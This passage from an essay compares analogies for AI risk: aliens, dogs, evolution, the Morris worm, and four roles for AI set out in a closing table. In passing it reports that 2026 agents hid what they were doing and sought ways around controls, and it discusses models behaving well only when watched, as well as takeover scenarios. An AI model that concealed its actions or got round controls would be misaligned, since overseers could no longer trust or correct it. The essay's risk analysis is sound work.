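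One critic noticed that Barnett went on to describe future AIs as "born directly into our society" to fill "human-shaped holes", which makes them sound like children. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage a picture, not an argument. Others said that nobody can think about an unfamiliar subject without analogies, and that a good one at least shows the speaker's assumptions. One reader suggested using analogies to find ideas worth testing but never to prove anything, which is close to Bartha's position.

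Another critic defended the comparison with aliens because it makes people less confident about how AI will behave. Nobody knows what aliens would do, whereas people who expect future AI to resemble today's chatbots may have a detailed but mistaken idea of it. Barnett replied that "alien" also suggests a detailed picture, of creatures that share none of our history or concepts and may be bent on extermination. The critic also pointed out that wrongly expecting a catastrophe would mostly cause delay, while wrongly dismissing one could kill everyone. That is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it isn't evidence that AI resembles an alien.

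Barnett makes the stronger case about what an analogy can prove, but his question about the two animals is more useful if one tries to answer it. Golden retrievers are gentle partly because people have bred dogs for thousands of years, keeping the ones that were safe to live with. Nobody has done this with chimpanzees. AI companies also select for good behaviour by adjusting their models until the models give answers that people like, so in that respect a model resembles the dog. The comparison fails if a model can learn to behave well only when someone is checking, and in 2026 some agents did try to conceal what they were doing. The comparison therefore suggests testing whether models behave differently when they appear to be watched and when they don't.

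Nate Soares, who runs a non-profit concerned with AI risk, has used evolution in a similar way. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, yet people don't try to have as many as possible. An AI might likewise end up with different aims from the ones its training rewarded. Critics object that evolution didn't train one set of people and then move them to a new environment, because each generation learns afresh. On this view, a person's learning over a lifetime would be a better comparison. This disagreement is more productive than the one about aliens, because it concerns a process that researchers can study in actual models.

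### Neither a person nor a familiar machine

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI is likely to wipe out humanity, but in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* they reject some arguments for that conclusion. One is that AIs will resent working without pay and take revenge. They call this *anthropomorphism*, because it assumes without argument that an AI would have human emotions. Another is that an AI will blindly carry on with a task, never realising that people would object to the results. They call this *mechanomorphism*, because it assumes that AI will behave like a stereotypical machine. An AI that was good at predicting the world would know what people wanted, but they fear that it wouldn't care.

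Kasparov is their example of the second mistake. In 1989 he said that a machine would never beat him, because machines lack intuition and imagination. Deep Blue had neither, but it beat him by searching huge numbers of positions, and it found moves that would have seemed inspired if a person had made them.

Thinking in terms of roles encourages the same mistake, because people know how the previous occupant did the job and assume that the newcomer must do it similarly or badly. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Barnett that the remedy is to look at how people make AI and how it behaves, but they disagree completely with him about what this shows. They expect advanced AI to be a new kind of entity, indifferent to people and likely to kill them as a side effect. Rejecting two bad comparisons does nothing to establish that, so their case depends on what they say elsewhere about how training shapes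 an AI's aims.

A cause-based analogy avoids some of this dispute. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) compares the incidents of 2026 to the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He reportedly wanted only to measure the size of the network, but the program spread much faster than he intended. Within a day it had infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet, and many of them stopped working. The worm had no feelings, ambitions or understanding. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the worm is a good analogy for what may be coming.

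*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* argues that society should even welcome accidents like the worm, because the damage was limited, the cause was a mistake, and people got a chance to prepare for deliberate attacks. The worm did lead to the creation of an emergency response team for computer security. But specialists could stop it by identifying the few methods it used everywhere and closing the gaps, whereas the agents at OpenAI looked for another way when they were stuck. The worm is therefore good evidence that software can do widespread harm without a mind or any malice, but weaker evidence that people will be able to clean up afterwards.

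### What would show that a role fits

Each of the four roles identifies a real risk, but none covers everything that happened in 2026. An assessor can use them together by writing down in advance what evidence would support each one. Decisive evidence for the species comparison might arrive too late to act on, so partial signs deserve attention long before then.

| Role | Risks it informs about | Risks it leaves open | What would show that it fits |
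|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology | Faulty products, misuse and careless deployment | Harm during development and testing, and agents that look for ways around controls | Companies apply known controls, and serious incidents stay rare as AI becomes more capable |
| Employee | Gaming targets, hiding mistakes and exceeding instructions | Many copies failing together, or acting before anyone checks | Copies catch one another's errors about as well as separate people do, and behaviour in tests predicts behaviour at work |
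| Strategic weapon | Races between countries, theft and treaties that rivals reject | Systems that act against their owners' instructions, and everyday harms | Inspectors can track the chips or models that matter, and victims can identify attackers |
| Separate species or culture | People losing control to something more capable | How likely that is, and harm from weaker systems or from people who misuse them | Systems pursue the same unapproved aims across unrelated tasks, and can keep running without people's help |
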